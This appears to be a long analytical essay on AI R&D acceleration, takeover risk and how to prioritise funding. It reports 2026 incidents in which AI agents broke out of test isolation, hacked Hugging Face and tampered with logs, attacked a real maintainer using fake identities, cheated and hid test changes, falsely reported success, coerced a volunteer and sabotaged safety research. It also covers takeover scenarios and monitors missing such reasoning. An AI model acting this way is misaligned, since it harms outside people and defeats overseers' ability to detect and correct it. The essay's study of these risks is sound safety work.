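The laboratories differ on whether AI has made them faster. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article, describes the safety report that Google DeepMind published in October on its Gemini 4 Argon model. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still needed a person's contribution. DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its research as a whole, based partly on a survey of 12 senior staff. Its index of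 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this difference of about 30 per cent was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

About six weeks later, DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement had sped up Gemini releases, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). The October report deserves more weight because it gave measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining how Google had caught up with its rivals. Both accounts could be true, since a company can release models more often without its underlying research getting much faster.

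Anthropic seems to have gained more. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research probably caused most of the speedup. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that matters most for forecasting, so outsiders cannot check it.

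A doubling of speed would not be enough to tell whether r is above 1, because companies would get a large one-off gain from handing work to AI in either case. The difference would appear only as the improvements fed into one another. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains have not yet reached the point where acceleration sustains itself, but are probably approaching it.

### What experts expect

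Experts put substantial odds on both full automation and sustained acceleration. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60 per cent chance that AI will do AI research without people by the end of 2028. Christiano puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds. Chan and colleagues, who include Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, do not predict an explosion. They do argue that a path to one fits the existing evidence and that governments should prepare for it now.

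Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view on the matter expected companies to keep their best research systems for internal use, which would hide the early stages of an acceleration from everyone else.

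These interviews are a weak guide to opinion in the field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers found many of them through papers on self-improvement or personal recommendations. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop held the same summer, in July 2025. It describes AI as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, and notes that some observers see this as a sign that full automation is coming. The interviews and the workshop both took place before the jump in automation that Anthropic and OpenAI recorded in 2026.

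The main sceptical argument is that the rest of the economy will adapt slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people have to reorganise their work before they benefit much from a new technology. Factories took almost forty years to gain much from electricity, since owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Hospitals, courts and power companies will adopt AI at least as cautiously.

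Chan and colleagues grant that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, setting up supply chains and satisfying regulators take time. But slow adoption in hospitals would not hold back an AI company, which does its work on computers, can measure its results and already employs the people who build the tools. AI software could therefore improve quickly for several years while most workplaces change little. The danger of an AI takeover would then come well before the upheaval in jobs and institutions that might have alerted people to it.

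Exame's *Por que a AGI pode não chegar como 'momento ChatGPT'* (2026) reports that a group from Google DeepMind and partner universities thinks the most likely outcome is a series of transformations, rather than a single leap or slow change, as AI drives advances in many sciences at once. The group could not rule out that progress will keep accelerating, or that current methods will reach their limits before the end of the decade.

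### How speed changes the choice

A fast takeoff makes misalignment harder to catch. Suppose a company spends three months testing each system before letting it design the next. At today's doubling time of six months, software improves by about 40 per cent during the tests. At a doubling time of one month, it improves eightfold, so the tested system could already be far out of date when the tests end. Ord adds that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors, and that larger jumps between releases would stop society from learning from the mistakes of moderately powerful AI.

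People already struggle to oversee AI agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work on security tests in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Chan and colleagues cite the case as a warning, because as people leave more of the research to AI, they lose the expertise needed to spot such behaviour.

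All of this favours work on alignment and monitoring before the acceleration begins. But faster progress also leaves less time for later decisions. A rival six months behind the leader has software half as good if quality doubles every six months, and one sixty-fourth as good if it doubles every month, so a small lead could quickly become a dominant one. Defences may also fall behind. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture vaccines and inject people one at a time. They also point out that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up.

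Faster improvement strengthens the case for preparing early, both to prevent catastrophe when transformative AI arrives and to manage what follows. This is especially true of safeguards that take a long time to build. *AI as Normal Technology* forecasts slow progress and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts rapid progress, so somebody who believes the second has more reason to fund those safeguards now.

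A slow takeoff would make a sudden AI takeover less likely, because alignment researchers could study each generation at length and correct mistakes before they became fatal. But companies and ministries would hand decisions to AI one at a time over a decade or more, and no single step would look alarming. Gradual disempowerment would make up more of the remaining danger, so work on institutions would matter more. If the slow takeoff depended on expanding chip production and factories, more countries would take part. Davidson and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would concentrate power in whoever owns the chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States, while one that needed factories would give more power to countries with a strong industrial base, such as China.

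The estimates of r are so close to 1 that a funder cannot safely put all its money on either fast or slow improvement. Learning the rate of efficiency gains would remove almost half of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. In Tadepalli's simulations, none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the runs with the fastest fifth. A few companies hold most of the data, and they could publish it long before anyone has to decide how to divide the money.

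## Why put preventing an AI takeover first?

Since nobody knows how fast AI will improve, a funder might divide the money evenly between the arrival of transformative AI and the years after it. Many people who work on AI safety would still put most of it into preventing a takeover. Their case has five premises:

1. An AI takeover would be permanent.
2. It would come before the other dangers.
3. Everything else people want from the future depends on avoiding it.
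4. It may be close.
5. People can do useful work on it now.

The list leaves out how likely a takeover is. A large enough asteroid would also do permanent damage and destroy everything people want from the future, but few people would spend most of the world's safety money on asteroids, because the chance of one hitting soon is tiny. So the case for putting takeover first also needs a reason to expect AI systems to try to take over.

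### Permanent, first and necessary

Christiano set a demanding standard for an AI takeover in his November 2026 Hinton Lectures. In the transcript he published with Wiblin, a takeover means that Donald Trump would have no more chance of stopping the AI systems than a lone citizen has of stopping the US military. Systems that powerful could keep anyone from building a rival, and software does not age, so a completed takeover would probably be permanent. A partial takeover might not be, because engineers can sometimes take back computers that AI agents have seized.

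A dictator with AI soldiers and police might also rule forever. Permanence is a reason to rank a takeover above a recession or a wave of cyberattacks, but not above other lasting losses.

The claim that an AI takeover would come before the other problems is mostly right. Gradual disempowerment would take years, as people hand over the economy to AI, and nobody will fight over other star systems until spacecraft can reach them. The exception is a coup by the people who control the first powerful AI systems, which could happen in the same few weeks as a takeover by the systems themselves.

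Preventing a takeover achieves little if the survivors then fall under a permanent tyranny, just as a space treaty is worthless to people who have lost control of the Earth. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover and, if it does, a 60 per cent chance of avoiding every other kind of permanent ruin. The chance of avoiding both is 48 per cent. Increasing either figure by a tenth of its value, to 88 or 66 per cent, raises this chance to 52.8 per cent. Preventing a takeover therefore gets no extra weight for coming first, and the choice depends on which figure is easier to raise by the same proportion.

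### Goals nobody chose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the most pessimistic case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares told Yascha Mounk in an interview that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on the planet will most likely die.

The argument for putting prevention first starts with how developers make AI. Before 2000, many computer programs stored years as two digits and would have failed at the turn of the century, so programmers found the faulty lines of code and rewrote them. Developers can't fix a modern AI this way because they don't write its behavior line by line. They write a procedure that adjusts trillions of numbers until the system performs well, and they can't look through those numbers to find out why one system threatened a reporter.

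MIRI's *The Problem* explains why this could be fatal. A system that can finish long and difficult projects has to keep steering towards a result despite obstacles. Stockfish, the leading chess program, does this without having any desires, and it keeps playing to win whatever its opponent does. But training tends to produce systems that pursue a proxy for the result developers wanted. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which were good guides to nutrition until junk food appeared.

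Whatever its goal, an AI system is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches the system off or changes the goal, and if the system controls more resources. People who might switch it off or change its goal become obstacles. Developers usually fix faults by letting a system fail and trying again, but they may not get a second attempt with a system that can outwit them. MIRI's research leaders therefore put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively.

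Critics most often dispute the inference that a capable AI will have goals. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argues that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things. The chess engine Stockfish is equally good evidence for both sides. It plays relentlessly to win, which supports MIRI, but it does nothing to stop people from unplugging it, which supports the objection.

When republishing the review, its author added that an Anthropic experiment suggests this might be starting to change. Researchers asked models to grade transcripts. When they told the models that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, about 74 per cent of the grades were favourable. When they said that a good grade would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3 per cent. The models let a consequence outside the task change their grading, but that is still far from having a lasting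 aim and defending it against their developers.

### Models that cheat for marks

Christiano's account does not depend on the AI having a strange goal. Developers give a model tasks, score the results and reinforce whatever scored well, whether the model did the task or fooled the scorer. If developers penalise the cheating they catch, the cheating they miss still scores well, so models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Soares described users' reports of the same pattern. A model that had to write a program changed the tests so that its program would pass. When told to stop, it apologised, did it again and hid the change.

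Learning to cheat on tasks can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment in which Anthropic told a model how to cheat on real coding tasks. As soon as the model learned to do so, it did worse on all of the company's misalignment tests and began to sabotage safety research, which nobody had trained it to do. The experiment shows what cheating can lead to, but because the researchers supplied the method, it provides little evidence about how often models would discover it themselves.

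In Christiano's scenario, an agent pursuing a high score on a hard task may find it easiest to seize the system that does the scoring. Because people will want that system back, the agent hides what it has done and, according to Fakti's *Paul Christiano*, comes to treat the people who impose restrictions as obstacles. One agent could not get far against a government, but BetaKit (2026) reports from the second lecture that, if progress continues as it has since 2018, billions of AI systems could outperform the best people at everything in four years.

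Such a swarm could break into computers, manipulate politics, design weapons and take over robots. Shutting it down would be hard because any company or country that gave up its AI would fall behind those that kept theirs, and the AI systems could disrupt attempts to agree on a joint shutdown.

Several things could interrupt this chain of events. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that an agent might get its mark and then lose interest in the computers it had seized, or might hold back because of the risks. People might also notice the problem while the damage was still easy to repair. He suspects that many people who disagree with Christiano doubt that such an incident could grow beyond recovery.

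What people should do about takeover depends in part on which account is right. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, argues that even mildly different stories of takeover call for substantially different research and policy. If an AI's goals can't be read and the first failure is fatal, governments should stop anyone from building superintelligence, and the book proposes strict monitoring of chips to make that possible. If the danger grows out of cheating, developers can look for its early stages in the models they already have.

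### The misbehaviour of 2026

Those early stages were easy to find in 2026. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Fakti, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They gained control of the computers that ran their own evaluation.

Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same path as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The incident is strong evidence that large numbers of agents can cooperate to break their developers' rules without being told to. It is weak evidence about power-seeking, because the agents were trying to get a good mark on a hacking test, where attacking computers is the point.

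Some other incidents had a more innocent explanation. Anthropic found four in which Claude attacked real targets after testers told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. The testers had connected it to the internet by mistake. The company then had Claude review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Worse incidents occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen of these came from Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies only to selected partners. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code,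 and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. These conditions made misbehaviour more likely but do not fully explain it, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. None of the agents tried to break out of AISI's secure environment.

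AISI's researchers then tested whether the agent had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the agent's working notes from just before the attack, added up to sixteen pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With all sixteen added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although when asked directly it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they added a section ordering it not to attack, it still did so in 3 runs out of 25.

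The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. In 12 per cent of its answers, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was fake. The researchers suspect motivated reasoning because all the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that let the model finish its task. Such reasoning also makes misbehaviour harder to catch. Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

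To find out whether Mythos 5 was an exception, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, though Astra usually described the results it was getting as fabricated in its reasoning. Four others did so in 0.3 to 8 per cent of runs, and two never did. When Anthropic replayed the original incident, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

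Newer Anthropic models attacked in at most 1 per cent of AISI's scenarios. They were much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Their better behaviour could therefore come from better alignment or from being better at recognising tests. AISI cannot tell which, and it tested the models only in hacking exercises.

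Agents have misbehaved outside tests too. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer rejected an autonomous agent's contribution to a software library. The agent then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into changing his mind.

None of this settles whether there is a danger of catastrophe today. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Its best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

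The review is therefore reassuring about the models of July 2026 but worrying about their successors. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will grow as models improve, and the doubled pace that METR estimates at Anthropic leaves less time to prepare.

### How close, and what anyone can do about it

Christiano's view of the timing has changed a great deal. In the 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave a 15 per cent chance of powerful AI by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040, which his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, called relatively modest timelines. In November 2026, according to Zvi, he saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down.

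Part of his evidence is a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that AI systems completed fewer than 2 per cent of them acceptably a year ago and now complete about 40 per cent. He also said that AI advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the decade before, and asked what would happen if machine learning, which is much like mathematics, advanced as quickly.

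None of this measures how close AI is to overpowering a state. A system that can do 40 per cent of these jobs is useful for freelance work, but it becomes a threat to governments only if AI research accelerates and the resulting systems turn against people. So the fourth premise is plausible, but it is subject to all the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion. The premise also affects which work is worth funding. A five-year research programme would not help prevent a takeover next year, but tighter security, live monitoring of agents and a practical way to pause development might.

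Supporters of takeover prevention disagree most about the fifth premise, that people can do useful work now. MIRI argues that current training changes a system's surface behavior without giving it the goals developers want, and that many problems will not appear until a system is too powerful to correct. On that view, most research on today's models is irrelevant, and the useful work is political. Christiano considers the available fixes promising but partial. He wants companies to slow down while security and governance catch up, and in his third lecture he called for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

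AISI's investigation supports a more hopeful view, at least about detection. The researchers could replay a real attack hundreds of times, change one part of the agent's information and see whether it stopped. Outsiders can also inspect the companies, as METR did for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, covering the risk from AI agents inside their own operations. People can therefore find and contain misbehaviour now, but nobody has shown that they can give a superhuman system good goals, and models that recognise tests will make progress harder to measure.

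### Objections from people who take the risk seriously

MacAskill agrees that a takeover is an enormously important risk but rejects the claim that it is close to certain. He calls the risk high but not extremely high, giving 1 to 40 per cent as an illustration, and wants people to pursue many partial measures at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. Defenders of the book accept that current alignment research is relevant but call it insufficient. MacAskill questions their confidence that it will stay insufficient once researchers have help from roughly human-level AI, extra time gained by keeping untrustworthy systems under control, and perhaps deals with those systems.

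He also thinks the message can do harm. He once tried to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but that person equated AI safety with stopping AI development, which they thought was a dumb idea. People who see a ban as the only hope may neglect easier improvements, or accept a centralised AI project that makes it easier for a few people to seize power.

Yudkowsky and Soares's defenders reply that anyone who favours the partial measures has to show that they will be enough, since measures that leave a large chance of a takeover do not keep people alive. They add that a slowdown would make sense even if the risk were 20 per cent rather than 90.

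They have a good point about the slowdown, and MacAskill himself says that the option to slow down later will be extremely valuable. But the gap between the estimates matters a great deal for dividing money between takeover and later risks. If the chance of takeover is 90 per cent, only one future in ten reaches the later problems, whereas at 10 per cent nine in ten do, so work on those problems is far more likely to help. Some of the gap comes from different expectations about speed. MacAskill's best guess is that full automation of AI research would bring three to five years of progress in one year, and he gives only a 10 to 20 per cent chance to a much larger explosion.

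Critch objects that effective altruists no longer neglect loss of control, so one more person working on it adds less than before. MIRI answers that the AI laboratories and the research community are not working on the problem effectively and seriously, so counting the people involved overstates the effort.

Another answer is that the problem has become easier to study, because researchers can now examine transcripts of a system deceiving its overseers instead of having to imagine how one might. Parts of the field also remain neglected. When UK AISI's agents misbehaved in July, the institute had no dedicated real-time monitoring of them and discovered the problem through a general security alert. Critch's argument therefore counts against calling for more alignment researchers in general, but much less against filling gaps like this one.

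The remaining objection is that companies and governments will pay for this work themselves, because nobody wants to lose control of their own product. There is evidence for this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi, reprints Dario Amodei's list of safety measures that seriously hurt Anthropic's competitive position. The company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back general release until June while it built stronger safeguards against hacking, and Amodei thinks this probably lost it a significant part of a several-month lead. Its filters against biological weapons are so strict that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. The US government also briefly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June over national security concerns.

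Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had drawn up his own list. Calvin pointed out that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic had also told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked real people were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, a statement it later walked back. Amodei defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility and conceded that the company could have handled the letter better.

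Conditions at OpenAI look worse. Zvi reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest, saying the companies were not being nearly careful enough. OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers the same week.

Self-interest gives companies a good reason to fix faults that customers notice, but a weaker one to prevent a takeover, because a company that slows down bears the full loss of its lead while everyone shares the benefit. Private money will probably cover everyday reliability but leave gaps in independent testing, outside monitoring and agreements that let rivals slow down together.

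A company's owners have some reason to prevent an AI takeover, because they would lose control along with everyone else. They have much less reason to pay for limits on their own power, so relying on their self-interest is an even weaker plan for preventing people from using AI to seize control.

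## Can the later problems be left to aligned AI?

People who put takeover first need not think that the later dangers are small. Many accept that dictatorship, new weapons or a slow loss of human influence could ruin the future. They still think nobody should work on these problems yet, because a trustworthy superintelligence would solve them far better than people can now. MacAskill and Moorhouse set out this deferral argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* before they answer it:

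1. Many of the later problems will arise only after superintelligence exists.
2. If superintelligence is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and the other problems will not matter.
3. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve the other problems.
4. So alignment is the only problem that needs work now.

They think it is often right to leave later problems to aligned AI. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand helps patients only in the short period before it does. They would also mostly postpone work on nanotechnology and on technology that reshapes people's preferences, though they want a few experts to study each.

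Readers raised a similar point about Christiano's 2023 forecast, which rated humanity ruining its future without an AI takeover or mass death as likely as a takeover by AIs that people build. One commenter thought that such a neglected danger could be a great opportunity for anyone who found a workable strategy. Another suggested that it would probably be considerably harder to influence than takeover, because by then people would already have had a huge amount of superhuman AI labour. If so, working on this danger today could achieve less than working on takeover, even if the two are equally likely.

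The argument for leaving the later problems to aligned AI assumes that capable AI help will be available before the decisions have to be made, that whoever controls it will use it for these problems, and that aligned systems will produce aligned successors.

### Problems that arrive before the help

AI can become good enough to cause a problem before it is good enough to solve it. The clearest example is a human power grab, in which a small group could use moderately capable AI to take complete control of a company or country. The more capable systems that came later would then work for that group. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because it would be easier for AI systems to seize power with help from people who already have some.

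AI could also disrupt public reasoning before anyone can use it to repair the damage. Governments and others spend perhaps 10 billion dollars a year on propaganda, and companies spend hundreds of billions on digital advertising, so persuasive AI would have a ready market. A system that writes a convincing case for any claim needs much less ability than one that can advise a government on how to regulate such systems.

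One fear is that AI will lead people to believe more falsehoods. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people will stop listening to arguments once they learn that AI can argue for anything. They add that AI could search for ideas that spread well whether or not they are true. Practical needs used to limit how far people's beliefs could drift from the truth, but that limit may weaken if those beliefs matter less to their survival.

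Leaving the later problems to aligned AI depends on people accepting advice from a superintelligence, including advice they dislike. A public that has learned to distrust machine arguments may reject that advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the biggest risk from radical new discoveries may be that society fails to take them seriously.

The cited evidence on persuasion is mixed. In one study, each tenfold increase in a model's size added about the same amount of persuasiveness, and the leading models were only marginally more persuasive than the human-written text. In another, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. Follow-up work suggested that the model succeeded mainly by citing relevant facts. If so, true claims have some advantage, although a dishonest system could invent facts.

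Both experiments used models that are now at least two years old, so they are a poor guide to what current systems could do over months of personal conversation. The results do suggest that AI could improve public reasoning if people built the right tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose AI systems that check claims and arguments as people read them, and forecasting systems that earn trust through a public record of correct predictions. Building that record takes time, which is a reason to start before a crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect competition to favour honest models, because they assume users prefer them. But users can also like flattery, so competition may not be enough.

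### What people lose by waiting

Some later problems will not become urgent for years, but people are already setting rules for them. For example, governments are writing laws and norms on autonomous weapons that could affect how far countries later build up drone armies. Early rules can last, as the Outer Space Treaty has for nearly sixty years with almost no change. But they help only if powerful states still respect them when much more is at stake, so they may fail, though setting them often takes little effort.

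Institutions also take years to build, and better advice may not speed them up much. In 2020, the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced the trial results. One possible reason is that the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Even if a superintelligence had read the trial data in seconds, patients would still have had to wait for the meeting.

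In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a broader version of this point. They accept that language models can improve political deliberation, but argue that people cannot speed up lawmaking and cultural change at will, especially in democracies, where good laws depend on public debate. They add that a race between countries encourages secrecy, which would leave the public with less to debate.

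The same delay applies to choosing leaders. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, and replacing one can take months or longer. The people in charge when superintelligence arrives will therefore probably have been chosen by voters and boards well beforehand.

Agreements to share power are easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets superintelligence first. The promise appeals to both sides because most people would rather have a guaranteed fifth of a vast amount than a one-in-five chance of having it all. For example, if a government values its share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, the first tenth matters more to it than the last. A certain 20 per cent is then worth 0.45, while a 20 per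 cent chance of everything is worth only 0.2. Once one side has won, its outcome is worth 1, and any agreement to share would reduce that.

The weakness of such a deal is that the winner could break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the commitment credible would be very hard. AI may eventually help by checking that both sides comply, but by then the incentive to sign may be gone.

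Bargaining power can disappear in the same way. AI researchers now have some say over how companies behave, because the companies need them and they can choose where to work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that researchers could organise and refuse to work for any company or government that crosses certain lines. Researchers would lose most of this influence once AI could do their jobs.

### Changing the help itself

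Early work can also affect what help AI gives, when, and to whom. Collecting good data on a problem, or working out well-defined questions about it, could let developers train a useful system months sooner. In a very fast takeoff, those months could determine whether the help arrives before the problem.

Officials also have to be able to use AI's help. When MacAskill and Moorhouse were writing in 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Changing procurement rules and training staff takes time, and a government that delays could face a crisis with worse advice than its citizens have. Even with access to the best models, leaders might ignore their advice, since they already choose many advisers for loyalty and shared ideology rather than impartial expertise.

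Developers decide whether an AI adviser will flatter a politician and help with any selfish plan, or challenge weak reasoning and refuse to help with a power grab. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a system instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. Somebody has to decide in advance what it should do if the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional, and how sure it must be before it refuses. Leaving these decisions to an aligned superintelligence would be circular, because they are part of deciding what to align it with.

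Who has access to aligned AI matters because an aligned system does what its developers or users intend. If only a few company heads have a superintelligent adviser, it will solve the problems they want solved. Anyone relying on aligned AI to prevent dictatorship is therefore also relying on whoever controls the AI to want to prevent it.

### What a 90 per cent discount leaves

These exceptions do not cover every later problem. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, accepts that work on problems that arise deep into an intelligence explosion deserves a large discount, because more AI labour will go into those problems, and early work on them is more likely to be irrelevant and has less predictable effects. But he argues that in many cases the expected value of such work can still be very high after a 90 per cent discount.

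He does not work through an example. The figures below are invented to show how the claim could be true. They compare one more person working on alignment with one more person working on a neglected later problem.

| | Alignment | Later problem |
|---|---|---|
| People working on it now | 2,000 | 20 |
| Extra effort from one more person | 0.05% | 5% |
| Value at stake (alignment = 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| How much a given percentage increase in effort solves (alignment = 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
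| Value of one more person (alignment = 1) | 1 | 25 |
| After a 90 per cent discount on the later problem | 1 | 2.5 |

The later problem has half as much at stake as alignment and is half as tractable, but one more person adds a hundred times as large a share of the effort. That person does 25 times as much good as they would in alignment, or 2.5 times as much after the 90 per cent discount. The advantage disappears if the discount is 96 per cent. If 200 people are already working on the later problem, one more does only a quarter as much good there as in alignment, even with the discount at 90 per cent. So MacAskill's claim is plausible for very neglected problems and much weaker for moderately neglected ones.

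The 90 per cent discount can be split into two probabilities. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that people must settle the problem before capable AI can help, and a 40 per cent chance that the early work still fits the situation when they do. Multiplying the two leaves 10 per cent of the original value. For drug discovery, the first chance is close to zero, so almost none of the value remains. For a treaty that governments will sign next year, it is close to 100 per cent and the discount is small. A funder should therefore estimate the discount separately for each problem. The discount already allows for the future AI workforce, so the funder shouldn't count that workforce again when judging how neglected the problem is.

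MacAskill responds to the worry about irrelevance by arguing that people can work on small, present-day versions of the later problems. Alignment researchers already do this when they test methods on today's models, hoping the methods will carry over to superintelligence. People could likewise work out what values to give current systems, or settle who may mine asteroids before anyone has to divide up other star systems. Such work also trains people who can take on the larger problem when it comes.

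New fields take time to become useful, though. MacAskill notes that AI safety and AI governance took many years to develop, and thinks work on the most neglected later problems looks more promising if AGI is at least three years away. If Christiano is right that superintelligence could arrive within a year, a field started from scratch now would probably not be ready. Only quick measures, such as changing a clause in a draft treaty or a model's instructions, could help in time.

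### Aligned systems and their successors

The deferral argument assumes that people have to achieve alignment only once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that risks from AI "are not one-shot" and can recur long after AGI exists. The first AGI might not be misaligned enough to cause a catastrophe, but a stronger, later system might be. Christiano assigns 7 percentage points of probability to takeover by successor systems, which covers this possibility.

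A well-behaved system could produce a dangerous successor without meaning to. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a leading plan for aligning superintelligence, in which people first confirm that their AI research agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Each generation of agents then helps produce evidence that the next is not scheming, and people hand over more of the research at each step.

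Scheming agents could sabotage the plan, or the researchers might recognize that they had failed to find a way to align the next system. Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI concentrate on a third possibility, in which the evidence looks convincing but is wrong. This could happen even if no agent were trying to deceive anyone.

Their reason is that safety research depends on judgements that people are bad at checking. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but nobody can safely test whether an advanced AI would seize power by giving it a real chance to do so. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge what they can infer from the results about the system they care about.

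They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose researchers run three tests, each of which misses a scheming model 20 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all three miss it in 0.8 per cent of cases. If the model passes because it recognises when it is being tested, the three tests can fail together, and the chance stays close to 20 per cent. Research by AI agents may be especially prone to shared errors, because copies of the same model have the same training and blind spots.

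Other sciences often correct such mistakes by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until better experiments and theories persuaded them otherwise. In alignment, the correction might come only after people had deployed a misaligned system. The agents' research could also be harder to check than human research, because training them to win reviewers' approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

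Some of these errors have already appeared. Bowkis and colleagues report that, when given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 per cent of the time. Many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch, and the argument that later ones will not be is theoretical. People also make mistakes in safety research.

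The risk over many generations depends mostly on whether checking each new system gets easier or harder. If, for illustration, each generation has a 2 per cent chance of building a successor that takes over, the total risk after ten generations is about 18 per cent. If better helpers halve the risk at each step, the total stays below 4 per cent. If each system is harder to check than the last and the risk doubles at each step, the total passes 50 per cent at the fifth generation. The deferral argument relies on something like the halving case, while Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to fear the doubling one.

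This reasoning favours alignment work that remains useful over several generations of AI systems, along with the means to stop when a new system looks unsafe. It is not an argument for moving money from alignment to space law. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that evaluating risks achieves little if nobody can act on a bad result. They add that if AI develops twice as fast, systems at each level of ability have half as long to work on safety before stronger ones replace them.

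### What AI can do as a safety researcher

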